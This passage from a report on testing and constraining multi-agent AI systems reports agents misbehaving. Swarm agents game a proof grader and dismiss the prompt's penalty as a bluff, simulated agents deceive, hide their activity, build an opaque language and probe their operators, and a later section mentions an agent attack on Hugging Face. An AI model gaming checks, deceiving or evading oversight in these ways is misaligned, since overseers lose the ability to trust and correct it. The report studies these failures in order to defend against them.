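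This method catches failures while they are still small, but larger groups can behave in ways that smaller ones don't. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents each build a computer game in 12 hours, and measured what fraction of their proposed changes made it into the shared code. That fraction fell as the groups grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so a team that stopped testing at ten agents would have missed most of the decline. At 80 agents, those two models proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them.

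In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) gives a mathematical account of one such change. He had agents repeatedly choose a name for the same object from three meaningless strings of letters, with no reward and no right answer. In each interaction, one agent named the object and another added that name to its memory, which held the last ten names. Tanaka tested populations of 2 to 32 agents running GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5, with five trials for each size and model.

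The populations drifted towards a single name even though no agent had a reason to prefer it. An undecided speaker still has to say one name, and the listener treats this random pick as evidence. The listener then becomes slightly more likely to say that name itself, so the random pick spreads. Tanaka calls this memetic drift. The number of interactions needed for agreement grew roughly with the square of the population, though his figures include only trials that had reached agreement by the end. At that rate, doubling the number of agents would require about four times as many interactions, so a stage long enough for 8 agents may be too short for 16.

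Tanaka also gave GPT-4o agents a choice between "Dog" and "Cat". With 8 agents, the winner varied from run to run. With 800, "Cat" won consistently, because a weak bias towards it now outweighed chance. In his model, the probability that the favoured name wins is about

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Gamma}}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{mNh}{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $h$ the strength of the bias, $m$ the number of names in each message and $\alpha$ how far one message moves the listener.

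Suppose $m=1$, $\alpha=0.2$ and $h=0.01$, which means an undecided agent picks the favoured name 50.25% of the time. The name then wins about 60% of runs with 8 agents, 98% with 80 and practically all of them with 800. A tester questioning one undecided agent would need more than 150,000 answers to tell this bias from chance. About a hundred runs with 8 agents would detect it equally well, because the group amplifies the bias. So small groups can help predict the behaviour of large ones, provided that the tester repeats the small trial many times and has a reliable law for how the result changes with group size.

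Such a law exists for naming games, and the experiments followed its main trends. Tanaka compares his model to the ideal gas law because it is a simple baseline. It leaves out unequal agents and structured networks, so it is not a sound basis for forecasting what 800 purchasing agents will do with a budget.

### Planting faults at handoffs

Builders can create rare conditions deliberately through fault injection. They delay, delete or falsify a message and record how far the error spreads. For the contractor's trip to Sydney, they would remove the departure city from the handoff and see whether the booking agent requests the missing city or fills one in.

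Testing with the city deliberately removed needs far fewer runs. If one handoff in 1,000 lacks the city and the agent guesses wrongly half the time, 100 ordinary bookings will probably show no mistakes, while 100 bookings with the city removed should produce about 50. To estimate the company's failure rate, the tester still has to know how often real messages lack the city.

Testers can easily cover faults one at a time. Ten agents have 90 possible handoffs, counting both directions, so five kinds of fault give 450 cases. But two faults at once give 101,025 combinations, and nobody will try them all. Testers also tend to plant the faults they can already imagine.

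Anthropic ran a controlled test of how an agent handles false messages. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, and relied entirely on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports, but no one told the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Unlike the scripted scouts, a real adversary could change its lies once the agent stopped believing them.

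Anthropic warns that making gullible agents more suspicious would worsen the opposite failure, in which a group ignores the one member who knows better. After a fix for gullibility, the builder should therefore repeat both the group-decision test and the test with the lying scout.

In September 2026, the company Emergence planted faults in whole populations of AI agents. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that the company ran seven identical worlds on different models for 16 days and staged phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted other agents' false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" another agent. According to the researchers, agents also tried to hide their activities and developed a language that people found hard to follow. Barkley does not report how many times each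 world was run or compare the results with undisturbed worlds. The study therefore shows that these behaviours can occur under such shocks, but not how often they occur or whether the shocks caused them.

### Pilot use with people watching

In a monitored pilot, a limited number of real users give the agents real work while staff watch the logs and can stop the system. The pilot brings in requests that scenario writers wouldn't have invented. At 200 bookings a day, a company would reach 3,000 bookings in 15 days, though the bookings wouldn't be independent of each other if the agents share memory.

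*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) describes a similar trial. Six agents worked for 14 days on a live chat server with email accounts, persistent file storage and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty researchers used them freely, some making ordinary requests and others looking for weaknesses. They found ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. That is a good result for two weeks' work, but it can't be used to estimate how often the agents would fail in deployment, because researchers who try to break a system don't behave like its customers.

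A pilot's usefulness also depends on what staff monitor. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of coding agents over long runs, found that the agents' behaviour drifted visibly while the phrasing of their private reasoning barely changed. Staff who skimmed the text for a change of tone would have noticed little, and would have done better to track the agents' actions, such as how often they deferred to one another or used a shared resource.

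It is unclear whether warnings come early enough to help. Akkil and colleagues report that their five towns had visibly diverged within a week, and they hope to predict collapse from early data. The company's own report says that agent societies reach tipping points suddenly, so people who monitor them may intervene too late. Both could be true if the early signs are recognisable only in hindsight. To find out, researchers would have to predict the outcomes of new runs from the first few days and count how often they were right. Until then, a company that runs a pilot should limit the damage agents can do before anyone reacts.

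### The gap between test and use

Simulations are simpler than the settings where agents are deployed. Deployed agents encounter impatient customers, software that fails halfway through a payment, and agents from companies that took no part in the test. Adding live news and internet access, as Emergence did, makes a simulation more realistic but harder to repeat under the same conditions. Builders can switch those feeds off, so it makes sense to test both with and without them.

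Testing in a simpler world can make agents look worse than they would in real use. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than its test agents, because they will have different histories and won't all run Claude. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so its experiments may exaggerate failures that happen when every agent acts alike. They may also understate failures between different companies' models, as the results from the mixed town suggest.

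Agents also change one another. A four-hour test begins with empty memories, whereas agents in an office keep months of notes about one another. Outsiders adapt too. If a company's purchasing agent always accepts the third offer, suppliers who deal with it every week will learn to make two bad offers first, which a test against fixed counterparts cannot show.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In Emergence's May study, an agent called Mira began treating the human operators as experimental subjects, testing whether her posts on a public billboard could influence them. Other agents realised that there were parallel worlds and tried to contact them. This shows that agents can notice they are in a simulation, but it does not show that noticing changed how they treated one another. An agent might behave better because people are watching, or worse because nothing seems real.

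Builders can check part of this gap directly by giving a copy of the system real requests, blocking its purchases and messages, and comparing its choices with those of the simulated agents. If the simulated agents ask for a missing departure city in 95% of cases and the copy asks in 60%, the simulation's failure rates don't apply to the company. If the choices match, builders can be reassured only about the behaviour they compared.

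### What a clean result supports

A single failure in a test proves that the failure is possible, but after 3,000 independent runs without it, a company can say only that it probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs with the same models, number of agents and permissions, and with similar requests. If the company changes any of these, it needs new evidence. For example, if it saw Mythos 5 agents make peace after a conflict and then switched to Sonnet 4.6 to save money, most such conflicts would end by force or not end at all.

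Whether a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the harm. If the company makes 1,000 bookings a day, that rate still allows almost one bad booking every day. The company can accept this if a bad booking means a ticket from the wrong airport that someone can exchange. For a mistake that deletes its customer records, it might want a rate below one in a million, which takes about three million clean runs to show. At four hours each, those would take nearly 1,400 years of running time. The company would do better to deny the agents permission to delete the records than to pay for that much testing.

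## Limiting emergent behaviour through architecture and constraints

If a company's database refuses delete commands from an agent's account, the customer records are safe from that command whatever the agent decides. An instruction not to delete them gives weaker protection, because it works only if the agent still has it in context when it acts, reads it as the company meant it, and complies. All prompts and any norms that agents adopt among themselves depend on these conditions. Permissions, message formats, spending caps and machine isolation don't, because software outside the model enforces them.

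Requests are still worth making, because they take little effort and often work. In an experiment in *Drift No More?* (2025), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, received a set of rules and then a series of conflicting demands about style. It broke its word limit on the second and third turns, then kept to it on the fourth after the experimenters restated the rules. The experimenters knew when a reminder was due, but in a multi-agent system the agent that needs reminding may never have received the rule.

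### Rules that get lost between agents

In the position paper *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this problem *constraint drift*. A safety rule drifts when it is still written down but no longer governs the action that matters. To keep its force, a rule must be available when the agent acts and attached to the authority under which the agent acts. Someone must also be able to check the rule against what the action would really do, and to reconstruct afterwards why the system allowed the action.

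The examples come from coding. A user forbids the agents to delete anything outside the authentication module. One agent summarises the task for the next, and the rule becomes "clean up irrelevant files". A cleanup agent that sees only the summary can then follow its instructions and delete a file the user wanted to protect. Similarly, permission to read a file can become permission to edit it, or a password can end up in a message between two agents that no user sees.

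Li and colleagues propose keeping each rule as a signed record outside the models, with a scope, a version and an expiry date. Before any critical action, separate software checks the action against the current rules. For example, if the rules let a patch-writing agent change files only in the authentication folder and forbid it to delete tests, a command to delete a test fails the check whatever the agent's memory contains. The checker can guarantee that the rules are followed only if every critical action passes through it and it predicts the action's effects correctly. They also concede that an instruction like "be careful with this data" may never become a precise rule, and they would leave such instructions to written policy or human review.

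They replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark of privacy leaks in healthcare, finance, legal and corporate tasks, and counted how many exposed information in violation of a policy.

| Where the check sits | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| On the final answer only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
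| On every channel | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

A company that inspects only final answers would see leaks fall to about a tenth of their former level, even though its agents still exposed as much as before. This is a good reason to put checks where agents exchange information. But Li and colleagues filtered old recordings, so they couldn't see how agents would respond to a censored message, for example by asking again in other words. They also didn't measure how often rules weaken as a run goes on.

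The strictest filter tested on the recordings stopped every leak but also removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A better-tuned filter let through 1.7% of forbidden exposures and kept all the permitted information.

### Handoffs, authority and separate contexts

A structured handoff, like the form for the contractor's trip, prevents one agent from leaving something out and the next agent from guessing it. Software can reject the form if the departure city is missing, but it can't check whether the city is right. If an assistant wrongly enters Melbourne, the form will still be accepted and the contractor will get a ticket they can't use.

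*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) compared plain and structured handoffs on 673 multiple-choice questions. In each pipeline, a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the problem with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. In the structured version, software validated each output and passed it on in a consistent format. Barrak tested eight combinations of models in these roles on three sets of questions. The structured version scored higher in 17 of the 24 comparisons and lower in five, by at most 2.3 percentage points. Its largest gain was 36.2 points, from 61.4% to 97.6%, on programming questions with a Claude Sonnet model in all three roles.

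The handoffs probably contributed little to that gain. The same model got 53.5% of the programming questions right working alone and 96% right as planner in the structured pipelines, even though the planner goes first and receives nothing from other agents. Something else in the structured set-up, perhaps the prompt or the required answer format, must have helped before the first handoff. The best structured pipeline on each set of questions also beat a stronger model working alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by little more than a point at most. Barrak estimates that structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models and could be eight to ten times slower.

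Strict formats also cause failures. In *MASLab* (2025), a comparison of multi-agent methods, replies in the wrong format made up between 22% and 57% of the failures of one framework, AgentVerse, when it ran on a small model. These failures are easy to notice because the run stops without an answer, whereas a guessed departure city goes unnoticed until someone reads the ticket.

Narrowing authority stops a sub-agent from doing something that the person who gave the order could not have done. In the design that *SARC* (2026) describes, the authority behind an action is the intersection of everyone's authority along the chain of delegation. If $A_0$ is the set of actions open to the person and $A_1, \dots, A_k$ are the sets open to each agent in turn, the last agent may do only what lies in

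$$A_0 \cap A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_k .$$

Suppose the contractor may spend \$3,000 on travel, the booking agent may buy flights and hotel rooms for up to \$10,000, and its sub-agent may buy only flights. The sub-agent can then buy flights for up to \$3,000. Adding another agent to the chain can narrow these permissions but never widen them, provided the system keeps a reliable record of who delegated what.

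*SARC* computes the intersection when the action takes place. This would have stopped the purchasing agent from closing a deal above its lowered limit. But an intersection restricts only single actions, not their total. Four sub-agents with \$3,000 each can spend \$12,000 together, so the company also needs one budget that they all share.

Giving agents separate contexts keeps one agent from seeing another's mistakes. If the agents in the AI Village had not shared files, they would have had to send the invented contact list by message, and each recipient would have had a chance to question it.

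### When one error produces more than one

Whether an error dies out or spreads depends on how many agents it reaches and how readily they accept it. Suppose that an agent with a false belief passes it to 5 others and that each accepts it with probability 0.3. One error then produces, on average,

$$R = 5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$$

new ones. Each new error does the same, so the tenth round of passing adds about 58 errors, if there are still enough agents who haven't heard the claim. Halving the probability of acceptance gives $R = 0.75$. Each round is then smaller than the last, and the expected total, counting the original error, is

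$$1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.75} = 4.$$

So a modest improvement can matter a great deal if it lowers $R$ from above 1 to below 1. A builder can do this with better checking, which lowers acceptance, or with fewer connections. If the error reaches 3 agents instead of 5 and acceptance stays at 0.3, $R$ is 0.9 and the expected total is 10. With both changes, the expected total is about 1.8.

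Even at $R = 1.5$, about 32% of errors die out because the first few agents happen to reject them. A tester therefore learns very little from seeing one planted false message disappear.

All of this assumes that each agent decides independently, has the same probability of making every error, and hears a claim only once. Agents that run on similar models don't decide independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

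Correlation can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose that half of all errors are obvious and no agent ever accepts them, while the other half are plausible and every agent accepts them with probability 0.3. A tester who averages over both will measure an acceptance rate of 0.15, calculate $R = 0.75$, and expect each error to stop after about four agents. But the obvious errors never spread, and the plausible ones have an $R$ of 1.5. The tester should measure acceptance separately for the most convincing errors.

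Mixing models is the usual remedy, but it seems to help less than one might hope. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Most of the agreement remained even when the models shared neither. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, so a company that buys the best model from each of three developers gets less variety than one that buys weaker models. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another model marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake, which makes a second model less reliable as a check on the first.

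However, they had each model answer alone and did not study agents that receive an error from another agent. Their results show that independence is a poor assumption, but do not measure how far off $R$ is. Mixing models can also cause new problems, as it did in Emergence World's mixed town.

### Caps and runtime monitors

A cap on the number of agents also limits how far an error can spread. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from deployed systems that involved runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries. A counter outside the model could have stopped any of these loops.

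Builders have to apply caps to the whole system as well as to each agent. If every agent may start three sub-agents, a system five levels deep can contain 121 agents without any of them breaking its limit. Where the work allows it, builders can cap the system at one agent. Science News reports on a Google DeepMind preprint suggesting that a team of agents often does worse than one agent alone, and in those cases this cap would not reduce performance.

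A runtime monitor is more selective because it intervenes only when a measured quantity goes out of range. Control engineers often pair a monitor with a fallback in what is called a simplex architecture. A capable but unverified program normally controls the system. The monitor switches to a simpler program, which engineers have proved safe, while that program can still bring the system back to safety. The switch removes the interaction that was going wrong because the simpler program does not respond to the other agents.

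The seller profnath could have used a monitor that switched its copy of *The Making of a Fly* to a fixed price as soon as the price doubled within a week. With the price growing 27% a day, the switch would have happened on the third day. A fixed price is easy to verify because it doesn't depend on bordeebook's price. For a booking agent, the fallback might be to hold all purchases and queue the requests for a person. That is safe for a conference next month, but not for a traveller stranded at an airport at midnight.

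It is much harder to build a verified fallback for an agent that negotiates by email, because nobody can state precisely which half-finished negotiations are safe to leave. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for agents that act in the physical world, lets the system respond to an alert by recovering and finishing the task, terminating safely, or handing over so that someone can make a new plan. Monitoring each agent separately can also miss problems in the group. If ten agents each spend 90% of their own limit, none raises an alarm, even if the company can afford only half the total, so someone has to monitor their combined spending.

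### What redesigns have gained

Most evidence on architecture comes from experiments that changed a system's design and counted failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 execution traces from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, which refers to a set of just over 200 traces, attributes 42% of failures to how people specified the system, 37% to agents working at cross purposes, and 21% to poor checking of the result. A large share of failures therefore began with unclear goals and roles, which restricting messages would not have fixed.

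Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the chief executive, programmers and testers of a software company. Defining the roles more clearly raised its success rate by 9.4%, and adding a step that verified the result raised it by 15.6%. These are useful gains from simple changes, but ChatDev still failed often, and such changes are unlikely to make a system like it reliable.

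Later work supports the list of failures better than it supports the size of the gains. The nearest thing to a replication is *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which had agents estimate probabilities under several forms of coordination. In one case, agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority abandoned its own. In another, each stage of a pipeline passed on a confident estimate without checking whether evidence supported it. Both match failure types that Cemri and colleagues had described, while a third case fitted none of them well. These are single cases, so they show that the failures recur in other systems but not how often.

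The list of failure types also depends on the architecture. Three of the 14, including losing the history of a conversation and repeating steps, require the agents to share one process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that these don't arise when each agent holds its own context. Other failures occur instead, such as a team never discovering that one of its members has an ability the team needs.

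The order in which agents speak can also change their decisions. In the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) generated 5,760 artificial credit applications and gave them to four agents with fixed roles, including a risk manager and a consumer advocate. All four ran on the same model, and only the order in which they considered each case varied. The last agent made the decision. With a small model, the approval rate ranged from 67% to more than 95% across the 24 possible orders, and it was lowest when the risk manager went first. For large models, Bajaj and colleagues give a range of 14 points in one sentence and more than 21 in another.

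If the agents vote separately and a judge combines their votes, this effect disappears because no agent goes first. But when the judge was the small model, the system approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. With a large model as judge, it approved 75% of the low-credit applicants and 90% of the high-credit ones. The new arrangement replaced one failure with another, which the larger model mostly avoided. This fits badly with the paper's claim that safety depends on how the agents are connected and not on model scale, because here it depended on both.

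### Whether agents should be free to communicate

Most of these limits reduce what agents exchange, and some designers restrict it severely. *Kaer* (2026) describes a system that forbids agents from messaging one another directly. An orchestrator breaks the task into an ordered list of subtasks, gives each to exactly one agent, and carries all data between them. A central register lists which agents may receive each agent's output. Ten agents then have ten links to the orchestrator instead of 45 possible links between pairs of agents, and one program can inspect all the data that passes between them. However, a mistake by the orchestrator can reach all ten agents.

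In a case study that Google DeepMind published on 3 September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues argued for the opposite approach. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they gave 71 mathematical conjectures to a research swarm of 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could use a public message board, direct messages and a shared library, which automatically stored every proof that the grading program accepted. The first agent to solve a problem locked it for the others. The prompt warned that any attempt to bypass verification would earn zero credit, but only the grader enforced this.

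In just under an hour, the swarm solved 37 problems honestly. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and discovered that the grader let it redefine the symbols in a theorem, so it could make an open conjecture trivially true without changing the wording. The library stored the fake proofs alongside the real ones, and agents that consulted it for good technique learned the trick instead. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

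Nine agents cheated without hesitation and five more after first refusing. One of them reasoned that the threat in the prompt must be a bluff, because others had used the trick without consequences. Another 24 opposed the cheating without being asked. Prover-beta examined the library, told three colleagues that the proofs were fake and demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats. Prover-rho confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it and posted a public warning. The other 62 agents noticed nothing and kept working until there were no problems left.

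The complaints had no effect on the run. In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, the forum user skybrian quotes the paper's statement that nobody monitored the complaints channel until the experiment was over. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the objectors also had no tool that could have stopped the cheats.

Paglieri and colleagues conclude that builders should give agents attractive channels that people can monitor and audit. In a passage The Indian Express quotes, they argue that agents without legitimate channels will only set up hidden ones. OpenAI's agents created their own message board before the attack on Hugging Face (METR, 2026), so isolation can fail. Paglieri and colleagues also recommend rules that the agents help to choose, with penalties that grow for repeated offences.

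The experiment is mixed evidence for open channels. It shows that agents can detect and report cheating without being told to, and that they need to see one another's work to do it. The Next Web adds that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs. But Paglieri and colleagues set out to observe how a swarm collaborates, and the reports describe no matching swarm without a library or a message board, so this case can't show whether isolated agents would have cheated more or less. Prover-theta found the flaw without help and might have taken all 34 problems by itself, but some of the other 13 agents that cheated might never have found it.

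The cascade calculation suggests that the library was the most dangerous part of the design. A file there can reach all 99 other agents, so the probability that each will copy it would have to stay below about 1% to keep $R$ under 1. A prompt is unlikely to keep it that low. The objectors' warnings also travelled through open channels, but a warning helps only if its recipient can act on it.

Builders also cannot count on any agent to object. The Cooperative AI Foundation knows of no evidence that any agent in the Hugging Face attack tried to report the others or stop them. A fair test of the two approaches would run the same conjectures several times with and without the library, and with and without a person who reads the complaints and can suspend the grader.

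Until someone runs that test, builders could keep the message board open and restrict the library. For instance, they could hold each accepted proof for half an hour while a separate program or a person checks it, and only then let other agents read it. In the DeepMind run, this would have kept the fake proofs out of the library until no problems were left. Prover-theta could still have cheated alone or described the trick in a message, and honest agents would have had to wait for one another's ideas. But half an hour is a short wait in a project that takes days, and the delay works without the agents' cooperation.

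## Finding which agents caused an outcome

When agents get past their limits and do harm, people have to find out what went wrong before they can fix it. *Causal attribution* means establishing which agents and which steps produced an outcome. It can fail because the record is incomplete. For example, if a company logs the messages its agents send but not the text they could see, nobody can tell whether a booking agent overlooked a departure city or never received one. Even with a complete record, the decisive step may be hard to find among hundreds of ordinary ones.

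Sometimes no single step was decisive, so better logs and analysis won't find one. In *diffuse causation*, many individually reasonable actions produce the harm together. Suppose ten agents share an allowance of 1,000 fare searches a day and each tries to make 150. The allowance runs out and every agent stalls, but no agent could have prevented this alone, even by making no searches, because the other nine would still have tried to make 1,350.

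### The earliest correctable error

Investigators usually ask whether a run would have succeeded if a given step had gone right. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, build a formal definition on this question. Let $\tau$ be a failed run, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that follows if someone corrects step $t$ and lets the agents continue from there. With $Y=1$ for success and $Y=0$ for failure, the decisive error occurs at step

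$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Y(\tau)=0 \ \text{and}\ Y(\tau^{(t)})=1\,\}.$$

The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success, and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. The booking for the contractor's trip to Sydney would have succeeded if the handoff had been complete or if the booking agent had asked for the missing city. The incomplete handoff is the decisive error because it came first.

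Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. They tested three ways for a language model to identify both: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time until it found the error, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The best scores were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Finding the agent is easier because a run has fewer agents than steps. The shorter logs average nine steps, and in a run of that length a random guess would find the step about 11% of the time.

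Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several recent models directly which agent and step caused a failure. On the shorter logs, GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step most often, 52.4% of the time. On the longer logs, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best at naming the step but was right only 39.3% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1% of the time. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs. A single long log would then change a score by 3.6 points, so the order of the leading models means little.

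Finding a step close to the one that caused the failure can also be useful. *DeFA* (2026) reports that one model, reading Who&When logs step by step, identified the exact step in 27.2% of cases and came within three steps of it in 60.9%. But three steps either way makes a window of seven, which covers most of the log in a nine-step run.

Zheng and colleagues argue that models often encode the answer without outputting it. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on small models of up to 7 billion parameters. On the largest, the probe found the step with the decisive error in 47.6% of short logs, while no prompting method exceeded 14.3%. However, the probe was trained on labelled examples. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, so a probe could score better by learning that pattern. The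 result shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model had already identified the step.

### What the log leaves out

Poor records explain some of the failures. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers cannot reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because the logs hold only the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures from three systems and recorded each agent's instructions and inputs as well as its outputs. An LLM agent that could search these full records found the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures were about 54% and 17%. These results are a strong argument for logging inputs, which takes few resources compared with most safety measures.

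Even with the full record, the investigating agent missed about 70% of the decisive steps. In Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed team, step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of the run and 52% for errors in the last third. Early errors may be harder to find because a bad plan can look reasonable until another agent tries to carry it out. The investigating agent also had the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, which a company often won't have, average step accuracy fell to 26.1%.

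### Disagreement over which step counts

Chen and colleagues, unlike Zhang and colleagues, define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent is supposed to check facts, the run can still be saved until the second agent misses the invention. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the checker, although the earliest correctable error is the invention. The instructions in *SearchAuditor* (2026) call for choosing the earlier step, on the ground that almost every failed run could in principle have been rescued later.

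A developer needs the first answer to reduce inventions and the second to improve the checker. The choice of definition also affects the scores. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines failures in an airline task, each labelled at the step where the agent gave up. In the 32 longer logs, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps 18 times and matched the label only 6 times. Another model's accuracy roughly doubled when its prompt explained this labelling convention, but it still did worse than a rule that always picks the last step.

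A low score can therefore mean that the labels were made for a different question from the one the model answered. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) partly avoids this problem by letting several steps count as causes of one failure. This makes the test fairer, but it leaves a developer with several steps to investigate.

### Injected errors and real ones

Because 184 failures are too few to train on, researchers also create failures deliberately. A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). To make each one, researchers injected one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. Every failure therefore has a known cause, but an injected error may not resemble one that an agent makes by itself.

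Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that success at locating deliberately injected errors often doesn't show that a model can work out what caused a failure. In 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, a simple word classifier identified the faulty step every time, although it read each step in isolation and so could not check one against another. GPT-4.1 read the whole run and found the step 58.8% of the time. The injection had also left the agent's recorded reasoning blank after the error, and models fine-tuned on these runs largely learned to detect such signs of interference. They scored 99.7% or more, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in the blanks, while models without that training lost at most 9.

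On a second dataset, a trained probe found 77.8% of injected errors and 30.9% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural ones. Some of the probe's drop may come from differences in the tasks, because all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of task. When Xu and Gao compared failures within a single kind of task, the gap shrank to 8.5 points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 68.

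Real incidents aren't always harder to diagnose than injected faults. *DataTrace* (2026) compares injected faults in data-processing systems with ten real incidents. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both, and the best one found the cause in 70% of the real incidents and 43% of the injected faults. But the two sets had entirely different kinds of fault, and nearly all the real ones were logic errors that raised no error message. In 22.6% of 208 failed coding runs, the top choice of the tool in *VERSE* (2026) was a step that human annotators had flagged.

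The ranking of methods sometimes holds for real failures, but the accuracy figures don't, especially for models trained on injected errors. A company can use these tools to decide where to start reading, but it shouldn't penalise a supplier based only on a tool's result.

### Eleven agents and a vote

The counterfactual test fails when more agents contribute to a harm than were needed to cause it. Suppose eleven agents vote on whether to make a payment, and a simple majority is enough. If the vote is 6 to 5 in favour, any of the six could have stopped the payment by voting the other way. Zhang and colleagues' definition selects whichever of the six voted first, which is arbitrary. If the vote is 11 to 0, the payment would still go through if any one agent changed its vote, so by the simple test no agent caused it.

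Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by asking how far each agent was from being decisive. An agent's action is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some change to what the others did. If $N$ is the smallest number of such changes, the agent's *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

In a 6 to 5 vote, no other vote has to change for a majority voter's vote to be decisive, so $N=0$ and each majority voter has degree 1. In an 11 to 0 vote, five others have to switch before a voter's vote becomes decisive, so $N=5$ and each voter has degree 1/6. In the fare-search example, three other agents have to stop searching before a fourth can bring the total under 1,000 by stopping, so $N=3$ and each agent has degree 1/4.

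The full definition also handles cases where one cause takes effect before another can. Suppose two agents each send an order to cancel the contractor's flight, and the first to arrive takes effect. Under the simple test, neither order is a cause, since either would have been enough. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same structure with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. In their treatment, the agent whose order arrived first has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and the other has 0. An investigator can reach that result only if the log records which order took effect.

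These degrees do not add up to 1. Their sum is 6 when the vote is 6 to 5 and about 1.8 when it is 11 to 0, so a company could not use them to divide a bill.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of *blame*, which depends on what an agent knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle is loaded, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the loaded rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10. They add that what an agent should have known may matter more than what it did know.

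### Dividing the outcome with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides an outcome into shares that add up to the whole. Imagine adding the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each one changes the outcome when it joins. An agent's share is its average change. For $n$ agents, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

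where $S$ runs over all groups that leave out agent $i$, and $v(S)$ is the probability of the outcome when the agents in $S$ act as they did and the others act differently. In the vote, "differently" can mean voting against the payment. The two measures then compare as follows.

| Vote | Degree of responsibility of each majority voter | Shapley share of each majority voter |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
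| 7–4 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| 8–3 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |

The degree of responsibility falls sharply as the majority grows because each vote is further from being decisive. The Shapley share falls slowly because it only divides the same payment among more voters. An engineer looking for one change that would have prevented the payment would use the degree of responsibility, while firms dividing a loss would use the Shapley share.

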